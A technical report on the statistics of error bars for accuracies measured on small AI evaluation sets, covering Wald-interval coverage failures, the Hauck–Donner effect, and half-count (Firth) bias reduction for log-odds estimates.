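# Bias-reduced and location-adjusted Wald inference for accuracy measured on small AI evaluation sets

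## Accuracy on a small evaluation set and the test behind its error bar

Location-adjusted Wald inference corrects the Wald test, one of the most widely used statistical tests, and its error bar when data are scarce. The ordinary test divides the difference between an estimate and a hypothesised value by the estimate's standard error, then treats the result as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. This works well with thousands of observations, but with a few dozen the result is often centred away from zero. The statisticians Di Caterina and Kosmidis devised the correction, which estimates this shift and subtracts it. A companion technique, bias reduction, adjusts the estimate itself to remove the leading part of its average error.

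AI evaluation is an obvious use for such corrections. Much of it consists of counting how often a system gets a test case right, sometimes with only a few dozen or a few hundred cases. This report calls a test case scored right or wrong a graded item. Researchers routinely use graded items to evaluate systems such as reward models and probes, and they often report the resulting accuracy with an error bar from the normal approximation.

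### Grading a reward model and a probe

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement when they train a language model. To build one, they collect pairs of responses in which a person or another AI system preferred one to the other, and adjust the scores until the preferred response tends to come out ahead. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their scores, s:

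P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Training then amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

Testing uses response pairs held out from training. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, count a pair as correct when the preferred response gets the higher score, by any margin. The model's accuracy is the share of correct pairs. Random guessing gives 50% on average. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, apply the same rule and count a tie as an error.

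A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that researchers train to detect a property such as deception from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an output. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe gives each text a score and flags the text if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The result is correct if it matches the text's label.

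Researchers often compute a proportion within one class only. Recall is the share of true cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The denominator of each is the size of that class, which can be far smaller than the test set. Some probe papers avoid thresholds. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. The AUROC is a different kind of quantity from these within-class proportions and needs its own error bar.

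### The binomial model

Suppose a researcher grades n items and y of them come out right. The observed accuracy is y/n. The true accuracy, p, is the share that would come out right over an endless supply of items of the same kind. If the items are independent and each has the same chance p of coming out right, then y follows a binomial distribution:

P(y right out of n) = C(n, y) · p^y · (1 − p)^(n − y)

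where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y items are the right ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, treat this as the standard simple picture of a language-model evaluation, and they use it to generate artificial evaluation data.

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Maximum likelihood, the most common method for constructing one, estimates p by the value that makes the observed data most probable. The log of that probability, without its constant term, is y·log p + (n − y)·log(1 − p). Its slope in p is y/p − (n − y)/(1 − p), which is zero at p̂ = y/n. So the accuracy usually reported is the maximum likelihood estimate.

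Another sample of n items would give a somewhat different p̂. The standard deviation of p̂ over such repeated samples is its standard error, equal to √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, the usual practice is to put p̂ in its place:

SE(p̂) = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

That substitution looks harmless, and most of the trouble with small samples starts there.

The same information can sit on another scale. The log-odds of p is log(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at an accuracy of 50%, about 1.10 at 75% and 2.94 at 95%, and it runs over the whole number line, whereas p stops at 0 and 1. Logistic regression works on this scale, so anyone who compares systems with a regression model ends up there. The maximum likelihood estimate of the log-odds is just the log-odds of the observed accuracy, log(y/(n − y)). For its standard error, note that a small change in p moves the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying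 SE(p̂) by that factor gives

SE(log-odds) = 1/√(n·p̂(1 − p̂)) = √(1/y + 1/(n − y))

### One calculation, read as a test or as an interval

The Wald statistic for a hypothesised accuracy p₀ is the estimate minus that value, divided by the standard error computed at the estimate:

T = (p̂ − p₀) / SE(p̂)

If p₀ is the true accuracy and n is large, T is approximately standard normal, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The Wald test at the 5% level therefore rejects p₀ when T lies outside those limits.

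Rearranging the test's inequality shows that the values of p₀ it would not reject form the familiar 95% Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96·SE(p̂). Bowyer and colleagues stress that this equivalence is exact and that the test and the interval rest on the same assumptions, so both are unreliable on small samples. A better-behaved test statistic also gives a better interval, made up of the values it does not reject, so a correction to the test should interest people who only want an error bar.

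In an invented example, a reward model gets 40 of 47 pairs right. Its observed accuracy is 85.1%, with a standard error of 5.2 points, and the Wald interval on the accuracy scale runs from 74.9% to 95.3%. On the log-odds scale, the estimate is 1.74 and the standard error is 0.41, which gives an interval from 0.94 to 2.55. Converted back to accuracies, those limits are 71.9% and 92.7%, so the same method applied to the same data gives a lower limit three points lower. The scale also changes the result of testing whether the true accuracy could be as low as 74%. T is 2.14 on the accuracy scale, which rejects 74%, and 1.70 on the log-odds scale, which does not. With 4,700 pairs and the same observed accuracy, the two intervals would nearly coincide. With 47, the choice of scale matters, and the normal approximation can't be equally good on both.

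Statisticians usually compare intervals by their coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have coverage of 95%. We can't determine coverage from a single interval on a real evaluation, because nobody knows the true accuracy. Statisticians instead choose a value for the true accuracy, p, and compute coverage from the binomial formula or estimate it by simulation.

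### Two meanings of "calibrated"

An interval is calibrated when its coverage matches its stated level. Bowyer and colleagues use the word this way when they criticize intervals whose actual coverage falls below the stated level. In machine learning, the word more often describes a model whose stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about three in four of the cases it gives 75% turn out true. *From Approximation to Emergence* probably means this second sense when it lists calibration alongside held-out pairwise accuracy as something to check in a reward model.

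The two properties are largely unrelated. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance that the higher-scoring response is the preferred one. Multiplying all the scores by ten increases the gap to 11, which corresponds to a chance of more than 99.99%. If the original probabilities were right, the new ones are far too confident. But the order of the scores hasn't changed, so the model gets the same pairs right, and the count y and the interval around its accuracy stay the same. An error bar on an accuracy can therefore be calibrated only in the sense of coverage.

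### How small the sets are, and why

Franzone and colleagues test their legal reward models on 156 preference pairs about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, but some of the qualities they test are covered by only a few pairs. In 91 pairs, the retrieved documents cover the question, and the better response answers it while the worse one refuses. In 47, the documents lack the answer and refusing is right. Another 12 pairs test faithfulness to the documents, 4 test legal correctness and 2 test completeness. Accuracy on the four correctness pairs can change only in steps of 25 percentage points. Franzone and colleagues use the 47-pair group to illustrate why they report Wilson intervals, a common alternative to the Wald interval, throughout.

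Probe sets can be even smaller. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception sets has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, so any false positive rate measured on it would be based on 27 items. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling language models, one model's validation set contained only two responses with an unsafe action, both from the same family of scenarios, so recall on that class can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports the recall of detectors for reasoning errors, which for one model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems was measured on only 80 errors.

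*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has the same pairwise format as a reward-model test, but it grades language models acting as judges. It asks them which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, over 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The Wald 95% interval is 60% plus or minus 10 points, about as wide as the one the paper reports, and its lower end is at chance, 50%. On a subgroup of 18 pairs, models improved by 17 points, or about three pairs, when they were not shown the prompt that had inspired the proposals.

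The table lists these alongside some larger sets. Its last column gives the half-width of a 95% Wald interval for the proportion, assuming 80% of the items are answered correctly.

| Items counted | Source | n | Half-width at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest examples in a deception set | Bajwa and Poesio | 27 | 15.1 points |
| Legal pairs where refusing is right | Franzone and colleagues | 47 | 11.4 points |
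| Reasoning errors to detect | *Auditing the Judge* | 80 | 8.8 points |
| Pairs of research proposals | Baig and colleagues | 92 | 8.2 points |
| All legal test pairs | Franzone and colleagues | 156 | 6.3 points |
| Personalised pairs on arts and entertainment | Ma and colleagues | 767 | 2.8 points |
| Harmless short prompts | Kramár and colleagues | 33,132 | 0.4 points |

Evaluation sets are often small because expert labels take a lot of money or time to produce. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and attorneys reviewed at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or close to $4,000 per contract. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had four researchers spend 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each batch of five prompts. The 45 prompts made nine batches, so the 92 pairs that remained after filtering took about 90 researcher-hours.

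Spending more money doesn't help much when the behaviour itself is rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) study how to train a probe when a model misbehaves so rarely that only one to ten cases have been confirmed. They set aside no validation data in their main experiments, because a developer with so few positives couldn't spare any. They could still test on a balanced set, because their stand-in tasks, spam and honesty detection, have enough labelled examples. A team looking for real sabotage would probably have too few examples to do the same. The shortage gets worse as models improve, because they make fewer errors on which to test a detector.

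Evaluators also divide sets of any size into smaller groups to find out where a system fails. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Bowyer and colleagues argue that a large total doesn't solve the problem of small samples, because success rates differ between sub-tasks and each sub-task needs its own error bar.

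Whether bias reduction and the location adjustment can help with numbers like these depends on whether the correction works for a binomial count and whether an evaluation score is one. A count out of 47 can take only 48 values, and at 47 out of 47 the estimated log-odds is infinite, which is awkward for a method that starts from an estimate and its standard error. A binomial count also requires independent trials, and test pairs may not be independent. The 92 pairs in TASTE draw on only 50 proposals. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses 414 test pairs, 77 of which were not labelled directly but inferred from other pairs by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

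## When the normal approximation fails for a proportion and for log-odds

The Wald interval can be very inaccurate even when the binomial model holds exactly. The normal distribution is continuous and symmetric, but the number of correct answers is always a whole number, and its distribution is skewed when the true accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. The standard error is also calculated from the same noisy estimate that is at the interval's centre, so the two tend to be wrong together. Using log-odds fixes some of these problems but introduces others.

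### Perfect and near-perfect scores

Suppose a reward model gets all 47 pairs right. Then p̂ = 1, the standard error is √(1 · 0/47) = 0, and the 95% Wald interval on the accuracy scale runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets a perfect score on 47 pairs about 9% of the time (0.95^47). The corresponding test divides by zero, so it rejects every accuracy below 100%.

With 46 of 47 pairs right, the 95% Wald interval for accuracy runs from 93.7% to 102.0%. The upper limit exceeds 100% whenever the number of errors is at least one but less than 1.96²·p̂ ≈ 3.84·p̂, where p̂ is the observed accuracy. On any set of 14 or more items, this happens with one, two or three errors. Trimming the interval at 100% removes the impossible values but doesn't change the lower limit, which is usually the one that matters.

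In most samples, p̂ differs from the true accuracy, which makes the standard error wrong too. The zero standard error is an extreme case. At high accuracies, a sample with fewer errors than expected makes p̂ too high and the standard error too small, so the interval is centered too high and is too narrow, and it can miss the true accuracy. A sample with more errors than expected gives an interval that is too wide.

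To measure how much this affects coverage, Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of several 95% intervals over all true proportions from 0 to 1. They included the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy that would not be rejected by a test using the standard error at the hypothesised accuracy.

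| Items | Mean coverage, Wald | Mean coverage, Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% |

The Wald and Wilson intervals use the same count and the same normal quantile, 1.96. They differ only in where they evaluate the standard error, so that choice accounts for almost all of the average shortfall in coverage. Using a wider quantile from the t distribution, the usual small-sample remedy for means, raises the Wald interval's average coverage only from 64.1% to 66.4% with 5 items and from 92.2% to 92.6% with 100. Agresti and Coull show that the Wald interval is wider than the Wilson interval whenever the observed proportion lies between 15% and 85%, so the problem is not simply that the Wald interval is too short. They attribute it partly to centring the interval at p̂ when the distribution is skewed.

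### One coverage sum in full

Coverage is worse at high accuracy than the averages suggest. If a classifier with a true accuracy of 99% is tested on 300 items, a fairly large set by the standards of those described earlier, the expected number of errors is 3. The coverage of the 95% Wald interval is the total binomial probability of the error counts whose intervals contain 99%.

| Errors | Wald interval for the accuracy | Contains 99%? | Probability |
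|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% to 100% | no | 4.90% |
| 1 | 99.01% to 100.32% | no | 14.86% |
| 2 | 98.41% to 100.25% | yes | 22.44% |
| 3 to 7 | (all contain 99%) | yes | 56.65% |
| 8 | 95.51% to 99.16% | yes | 0.79% |
| 9 or more | 95.07% to 98.93% at 9 errors, lower after that | no | 0.36% |

With 300 items and a true accuracy of 99%, the probability of no errors is 0.99^300, and the probability of exactly one is 300 · 0.01 · 0.99^299. The probabilities in the "yes" rows, where the interval contains the true accuracy, add up to 79.9%, so a nominal 95% interval misses it in about one sample in five.

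In the row for one error, the observed accuracy is 99.67%, which is 0.67 points too high. The true standard error is 0.57 points, so this is an ordinary sample, about 1.2 standard errors from the truth. But the standard error estimated from a single error is only 0.33 points, which puts the truth 2.003 estimated standard errors away, just outside the limit of 1.96. With nine errors, the Wald standard error is too large instead. The estimate is 3.5 true standard errors too low, a very unlikely result, but only 2.03 Wald standard errors too low. If the researcher could use the true standard error, the test would wrongly reject 99% only when there were seven or more errors, and coverage would be 96.7%.

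The misses also fall almost entirely on one side. A good 95% interval should lie wholly above the true value in about 2.5% of samples and wholly below it in another 2.5%, but here the figures are 19.8% and 0.4%. A developer who quotes the lower limit as an accuracy the system almost certainly reaches would overstate the system's accuracy about one time in five.

### Why the number of errors matters more than the number of items

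The poor coverage with 300 items comes from the small expected number of errors rather than the size of the test set. With 3,000 items and a true accuracy of 99.9%, the expected number of errors would still be 3, and coverage would be no better, at 79.7%. With 30 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the expected number is again 3, and coverage is 80.9%.

The skewness of the error count is one way to see why. For an error rate q it equals

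(1 − 2q) / √(nq(1 − q))

When q is small, this is close to 1/√(nq), and nq is the expected number of errors. The interval itself behaves in the same way. When errors are rare, the standard error of the error count x is close to √x, so the Wald interval for the expected number of errors, γ, is roughly x ± 1.96·√x. It contains γ when (x − γ)² is at most 3.84·x, which works out as

γ + 1.92 − 1.96·√(γ + 0.96) ≤ x ≤ γ + 1.92 + 1.96·√(γ + 0.96)

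For γ = 3 the limits are 1.02 and 8.82, so the interval contains the true value when there are two to eight errors, as in the table. The limits don't depend on the number of items.

This matters for large sets too. Kramár and colleagues' set has 33,132 harmless short prompts, but a probe that wrongly flagged one such prompt in 10,000 would raise only about three false alarms on the whole set, and the Wald interval for its false positive rate would have much the same problems. A margin of error that is small relative to an accuracy of 99% can also be larger than the error rate. In the 300-item example, the margin based on the true standard error is 1.1 points, while the error rate is 1 point. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for defining the margin of error relative to the size of the proportion.

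Small evaluation sets with high accuracy have both problems. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found Wald coverage of 60% or less in some simulations with fewer than 50 texts.

### Lucky and unlucky test sets

Coverage doesn't improve steadily with sample size. In the example, reducing n from 300 to 295 raises coverage from 79.9% to 94.5%. With one error in 295 items, the interval for the expected number of errors extends up to 2.957, so it just includes the true value of 2.95. With one error in 300 items, the true value is 3, just outside the interval. Exactly one error occurs about 15% of the time, so coverage changes by about 15 percentage points depending on whether that outcome's interval includes the true value.

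Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, base their case against the Wald interval mainly on these jumps in coverage. They call a combination of sample size n and true proportion p "lucky" when coverage is near or above the stated level and "unlucky" when it is much lower. Unlucky combinations occur even at a true proportion of 50%, where the binomial distribution is symmetric and the normal approximation should work best. At that proportion, the nominal 95% interval has coverage of 95.1% with 17 items, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. At a true proportion of 20% (or 80%, by symmetry), coverage falls from 94.6% with 30 items to 92.8% with 98, despite more than three times the data. A tiny change in the true proportion can also lower coverage sharply. With 100 items, it drops from 95.2% at a proportion of 10.6% to 91.1% at 10.7%.

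Their most dramatic example has a true proportion of 0.5%, chosen to represent defective products in a factory, though it could equally be the error rate of a very good classifier. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% as n rises to 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592, when the interval for exactly one error no longer contains the true proportion. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at n = 953 and falls again at n = 954, when the interval for two errors also misses the true proportion. The table adds the expected number of errors to their list of the sample sizes at which coverage drops.

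| Items | Expected errors | Coverage just after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 592 | 3.0 | 79.2% |
| 954 | 4.8 | 85.2% |
| 1,279 | 6.4 | 87.5% |
| 1,583 | 7.9 | 88.9% |
| 1,876 | 9.4 | 89.8% |

The drops in coverage get smaller as the expected number of errors grows, but even with nearly 1,900 items the interval can miss the true value twice as often as it should.

Raising the confidence level doesn't help. With 20 items, the nominal 99% Wald interval doesn't reach 99% coverage at any true proportion, and its average coverage is 88.3%. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage stays below 99% at every true proportion for all sample sizes up to 45.

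They trace the errors to discreteness and skewness, and judge discreteness the larger source for two-sided intervals. For one-sided limits, skewness can matter more, which fits the lopsided misses in the 300-item example. These findings are compatible with Agresti and Coull's averages, which point to the standard error, because averaging over p smooths out the jumps in coverage that discreteness causes as n and p change. The averages show the level around which coverage fluctuates, and for the Wald interval that level is too low. The Wilson interval's coverage also jumps, but around 95%. Some jumping is unavoidable for any interval that depends only on the count, unless the researcher adds artificial randomness. A correction to the Wald statistic may therefore raise the level, but it can't remove the jumps.

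### Textbook rules of thumb

Because the Wald interval has problems, introductory textbooks usually state conditions for using it. The best-known rule is that np and n(1 − p) should both be at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter versions. Brown and colleagues found several variants in 11 popular texts. Some require np(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10, some use p̂ in place of p, and some require that p̂ ± 3 standard errors exclude 0 and 1. Others require only that n be "quite large", or accept 50 items unless p is very small.

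None of these rules works well. A researcher can't check a rule about p, because p is unknown. A test set can also satisfy such a rule comfortably and still not get good coverage. With 40 items and a true accuracy of 50%, the expected counts are 20 successes and 20 errors, but coverage is 91.9%. Rules about p̂ are easy to check, but Brown and colleagues object that coverage is a property of a procedure over all possible samples, so one sample can't establish it. This objection is slightly too strong, because a researcher could decide in advance to use the Wald interval when the rule allows it and another interval when it doesn't, then compute the coverage of the combined procedure, though that would no longer be the coverage of a Wald interval.

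The rule doesn't ensure good coverage even in very large samples. Using the same approximation for rare errors as above, Brown and colleagues show that if the rule requires at least 5 expected successes and 5 expected errors, worst-case coverage in such samples is at most about 87%. Requiring 10 of each raises that limit only to about 93%. The rule does exclude the 300-item example, which has 3 expected errors, so it is useful as a crude warning against the worst cases.

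### The same data on the log-odds scale

An interval computed on the log-odds scale can't extend below 0% or above 100%, because every finite log-odds converts back to an accuracy strictly between those bounds. For 46 right out of 47, the estimate is log(46/1) = 3.83 and the standard error is √(1/46 + 1/1) = 1.01. The limits are 1.85 and 5.81, which convert to accuracies of 86.4% and 99.7%. The Wald interval on the accuracy scale had a lower limit of 93.7% for the same data, seven points higher.

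The log-odds interval is long when there are few errors. Almost all of its standard error, √(1/y + 1/(n − y)), then comes from the second term, which depends only on the number of errors. With one error, the standard error is at least 1 however many items the set contains, so the interval runs from about a seventh of the estimated odds to about seven times those odds. With 4 errors the factor is about 2.7, and with 25 it is about 1.5. Brown and colleagues found that with 50 items, this interval has good coverage as long as the true proportion is away from 0 and 1, but they consider it unnecessarily long. On average it is even longer than the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities to guarantee at least 95% coverage and which they regard as wastefully cautious.

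In the 300-item example, the log-odds interval contains the true accuracy when there are one to six errors and misses it when there are seven or more. With no errors, which has a probability of 4.9%, the estimate is log(300/0), so both it and its standard error are infinite. Coverage is 96.7% if the researcher treats the interval in that case as including every possible accuracy, and 91.8% if a missing interval counts as a failure. Both figures are far better than the 79.9% for the proportion interval. When a finite log-odds interval misses, it lies wholly below the true accuracy, whereas the proportion interval usually misses by lying above it.

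Infinite estimates of the log-odds are common on small sets. A probe with a true false positive rate of 5% has about a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms on 27 honest examples, which makes the estimate infinite.

### Weaker evidence from better scores

A perfect score does something even odder to the Wald test on the log-odds scale. If θ₀ is the log-odds of the hypothesised accuracy, the statistic is

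T = √(n·p̂(1 − p̂)) · [log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) − θ₀]

As p̂ approaches 1, the bracket grows without limit, but the square root shrinks faster, so T goes to 0. With 47 correct answers out of 47, the test therefore rejects no hypothesized accuracy, not even 1%. On the accuracy scale, the same data rejected every accuracy below 100%.

Beyond some point, moving the estimate further from the hypothesised value makes the Wald statistic smaller, and this starts before the score is perfect. This is called the Hauck–Donner effect, after the two statisticians who described it in logistic regression in 1977. *Location-adjusted Wald statistics for scalar parameters* (Di Caterina and Kosmidis, 2019) gives an example with 32 items and a hypothesised accuracy of 50%, the expected accuracy of random guessing in a pairwise test. The last column of the table is the exact binomial probability that a guesser would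 do at least as well.

| Right out of 32 | Log-odds | Standard error | Wald statistic | Chance for a guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.95 | 0.53 | 3.640 | 1 in 104,000 |
| 29 | 2.27 | 0.61 | 3.741 | 1 in 782,000 |
| 30 | 2.71 | 0.73 | 3.708 | 1 in 8.1 million |
| 31 | 3.43 | 1.02 | 3.380 | 1 in 130 million |
| 32 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 1 in 4.3 billion |

The evidence against guessing gets stronger with every row, but the Wald statistic peaks at 29 and the location-adjusted statistic at 30. The decline doesn't change the result of a test at the 5% level until the last row, since 3.380 is still far above 1.96. The last row is a practical problem, however. In a set of 47 pairs, 46 right answers give T = 2.07 against a hypothesised accuracy of 85%, which is enough to reject it, but 47 right answers give T = 0.

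### Detecting the effect

Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, turns this oddity into something that software can check. Nobody can see from a single fitted model whether the statistic has passed its peak, but the slope of the curve at the estimate is computable. Write β̂ for the estimate, β₀ for the hypothesised value and V for the estimated variance, the square of the standard error. The slope of T is

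(1/√V) · [1 − ((β̂ − β₀)/2) · (V′/V)]

where V′ is the rate at which V changes as the estimate changes. If the estimate is above the hypothesised value and the slope is negative, the effect is present. In other words, the standard error is growing faster, in proportion, than the distance it divides.

For a single accuracy on the log-odds scale, the condition simplifies to

(θ̂ − θ₀) · (2p̂ − 1) > 2

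where θ̂ is the log-odds of p̂. Since 2p̂ − 1 is always less than 1, the estimate must be more than 2 away from the hypothesised log-odds, so the odds must differ by a factor of at least 7.4. Against a hypothesised accuracy of 50%, Yee finds that the turning point is a log-odds of about 2.40, or odds of 11 to 1. That corresponds to an accuracy of 91.7%, between the 29 and 30 right answers where the statistic turned in the table. The same formula puts the turning point at 97.1% for a hypothesised accuracy of 80% and at 98.6% for one of 90%. The number of items cancels out, so a larger test set doesn't remove the effect. It does make the statistic larger overall, which usually keeps it well clear of 1.96.

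Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Hauck and Donner's original data have two groups of 100, with 25 successes in the first. As the number of successes in the second group rises, the Wald statistic for the difference grows until there are 91 successes, then falls. Yee grades the severity of this effect from "faint" to "extreme" by the slope and curvature of the statistic's curve. On this scale, the effect is already "weak" at 70 successes because the statistic has begun to level off. An evaluator who compared two systems on 100 items each could see the same pattern if one system were much better than the other.

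Yee also derives a warning sign from the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the estimate and at the hypothesised value. In a model with one parameter, if the effect is present, the squared Wald statistic should be less than about three-fifths of the likelihood ratio statistic. In the 32-item example the ratio is 0.65 at 28 right answers, 0.57 at 29 and 0.47 at 30, so it falls below the threshold one item before the effect begins. In Hauck and Donner's data, which have two parameters, it falls below the threshold two successes after the effect begins. Similarly, when the effect is present, the squared Wald statistic should be less than a quarter of the squared score statistic, which is based on the slope of the log-likelihood at the hypothesised value. But Yee's proof scales the score statistic by the information at the estimate. If it is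 scaled by the information at the hypothesised value, as is more usual, the ratio at 30 right answers is 0.56 even though the effect is present, so anyone who applied the rule to ordinary software output would miss the effect.

The consequences can be severe in regression models, where software prints a Wald statistic for every coefficient. In a wine-tasting data set that Yee reanalyses, one coefficient has an estimate of 21.53 and a standard error of 11,433. Both diverge to infinity, and these are the values they had reached when the fitting algorithm stopped. The Wald p-value is 1.00, which gives no evidence that the coefficient differs from zero, while the likelihood ratio test gives 0.006. The effect also occurs when a logistic regression can classify the data almost perfectly, as successful probes tend to do.

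For coefficients that show the effect, Yee recommends the likelihood ratio test or a modified Wald test, which computes the standard error at the hypothesised value and can't show the effect. The likelihood ratio test and the more thorough version of the modified Wald test both require refitting the model with the coefficient held at that value. The ordinary Wald statistic is appealing in large part because it avoids such refits, especially when a researcher has many coefficients to test.

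## Bias reduction: adding half a success and half a failure

The observed accuracy y/n is an unbiased estimate of the true accuracy p, even with four items, because the expected number of right answers on n independent items is np. The log-odds of the observed accuracy, however, is a biased estimate of the true log-odds. The simplest correction adds half a success and half a failure to the counts before taking the logarithm. This improves the estimate of the log-odds but often makes the Wald test worse.

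### Where the bias comes from

The bias of an estimator is its average over repeated samples minus the true value. Kosmidis (2013) stresses in *Bias in parametric estimation* that bias depends on the scale. If an estimator is unbiased for a quantity, a function of the estimator can still be biased for the same function of the quantity.

Suppose the true accuracy is 90%, a log-odds of 2.20. An observed accuracy of 93% gives a log-odds that is 0.39 too high, while 87% gives one that is only 0.30 too low. The log-odds curve gets steeper towards 100%, so errors of equal size in the accuracy don't cancel. The average effect is roughly half the curvature of the log-odds at p times the variance of the observed accuracy:

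½ · (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²) · p(1 − p)/n = (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p))

The bias is positive when accuracy is above 50% and negative when it is below, so on average the estimated log-odds is too far from zero. Rainey and McCaskey (2021), in *Estimating logit models with small samples*, warn political scientists about the same bias in logistic regression coefficients.

| Items | True accuracy | Expected errors | Leading bias | Standard error | Ratio |
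|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 20 | 0.022 | 0.236 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 98% | 1 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.48 |

With 200 items, the bias is negligible compared with the standard error. With 50 items and an accuracy of 98%, it is about half a standard error. The ratio of bias to standard error is (2p − 1)/(2√(np(1 − p))), which is half the skewness of the error count. At high accuracy, this ratio depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors.

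The figure of 0.49 is only the leading term of an expansion that works well when both right and wrong answers are plentiful. At a true accuracy of 98%, a perfect score on 50 items has a probability of 36% and gives an infinite log-odds, so the estimator has no finite average. Excluding perfect scores makes the average finite, but it is then 3.53, compared with a true value of 3.89, so the bias changes from positive to negative.

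### The half-count correction

Adding a constant a to both counts changes the log-odds by about a/(np) − a/(n(1 − p)), which equals −2a times the leading bias. Setting a = ½ therefore cancels it, and the corrected estimate is

log((y + ½)/(n − y + ½))

Kosmidis (2009), in *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias*, traces this correction to Haldane (1955) and Anscombe (1956). The remaining bias shrinks with the square of the sample size. It is about 0.0001 in the 200-item example but −0.16 in the 50-item example, because an expansion can't be very accurate when only one error is expected.

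The corrected estimate is also finite for every count, as the invented 47-pair reward-model test illustrates.

| Right out of 47 | Ordinary log-odds | Half-count log-odds | Half-count estimate as an accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −infinity | −4.55 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 84.4% |
| 46 | 3.83 | 3.43 | 96.9% |
| 47 | infinity | 4.55 | 99.0% |

The last column, (y + ½)/(n + 1), is a biased estimate of the accuracy, so someone who reports only an accuracy should still report y/n.

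Practice varies on when to add the halves. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for models that represent microscopy images, adds them to a table of four counts only when one count is zero, because adding them every time would shift the average odds ratio away from 1 when there is no real effect. That reason applies to the odds ratio itself. For the log odds ratio, MRC CBU's *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios* cites the advice to add a half to every cell, which minimises the bias. For a single accuracy, the zero-only rule removes the infinite estimates but leaves the bias of 0.022 in the 200-item example, where perfect scores almost never occur. In the 50-item example, the zero-only rule has a bias of 0.03 and happens to do better than the full correction.

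No estimator can remove the bias completely when n is fixed. The average of any finite estimator based on y is a polynomial in p, which stays bounded as p approaches 1, while the log-odds grows without limit. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, removes the bias by letting the sample size vary. The researcher grades items until r are right, then grades new items until r are wrong, and computes an exactly unbiased estimate from the two sample sizes. Keeping the root-mean-square error below 0.2 takes r = 27, which means grading an average of 300 items at 90% accuracy and about 1,380 at 98%, more than most evaluators of small, expensive sets could afford.

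### Firth's adjusted scores and the Jeffreys penalty

An obvious alternative is to estimate the bias and subtract it. For 46 right out of 47, the estimated bias is 0.49, which lowers the log-odds from 3.83 to 3.34. For 47 out of 47, the log-odds and the estimated bias are both infinite, so the subtraction is undefined. Resampling methods can fail even with one error, because a sample that omits it has infinite log-odds. The jackknife leaves out each item in turn, including the error. The bootstrap draws new samples from the data, and about 36% of them contain no errors. Kosmidis and Lunardon (2021), in *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions*, classify the established general methods and find that only one, published by David Firth in 1993, doesn't need the original estimate.

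Firth's method changes the equation that defines the estimate. Maximum likelihood sets the slope of the log-likelihood, called the score, to zero. For a single accuracy on the log-odds scale, the score is y − np, which gives p = y/n. Firth subtracts the leading bias multiplied by the information, which is one over the squared standard error, or np(1 − p). That product is p − ½, so the new equation is

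y − np − (p − ½) = 0

and its solution is p = (y + ½)/(n + 1). The log-odds of this value is the half-count estimate.

Maximising the log-likelihood plus a penalty of ½·log(np(1 − p)) gives the same equation. Apart from a constant, this penalty is the logarithm of Jeffreys' prior, a default prior in Bayesian statistics that is proportional to the square root of the information. The corrected estimate is therefore the peak of the posterior distribution under that prior, as *Mean and median bias reduction in generalized linear models* (2018) notes for logistic regression. This holds only on the log-odds scale. On the accuracy scale, Jeffreys' prior is highest near 0% and 100%, and for 40 right out of 47 the posterior peaks at 85.9%, slightly above the observed 85.1%.

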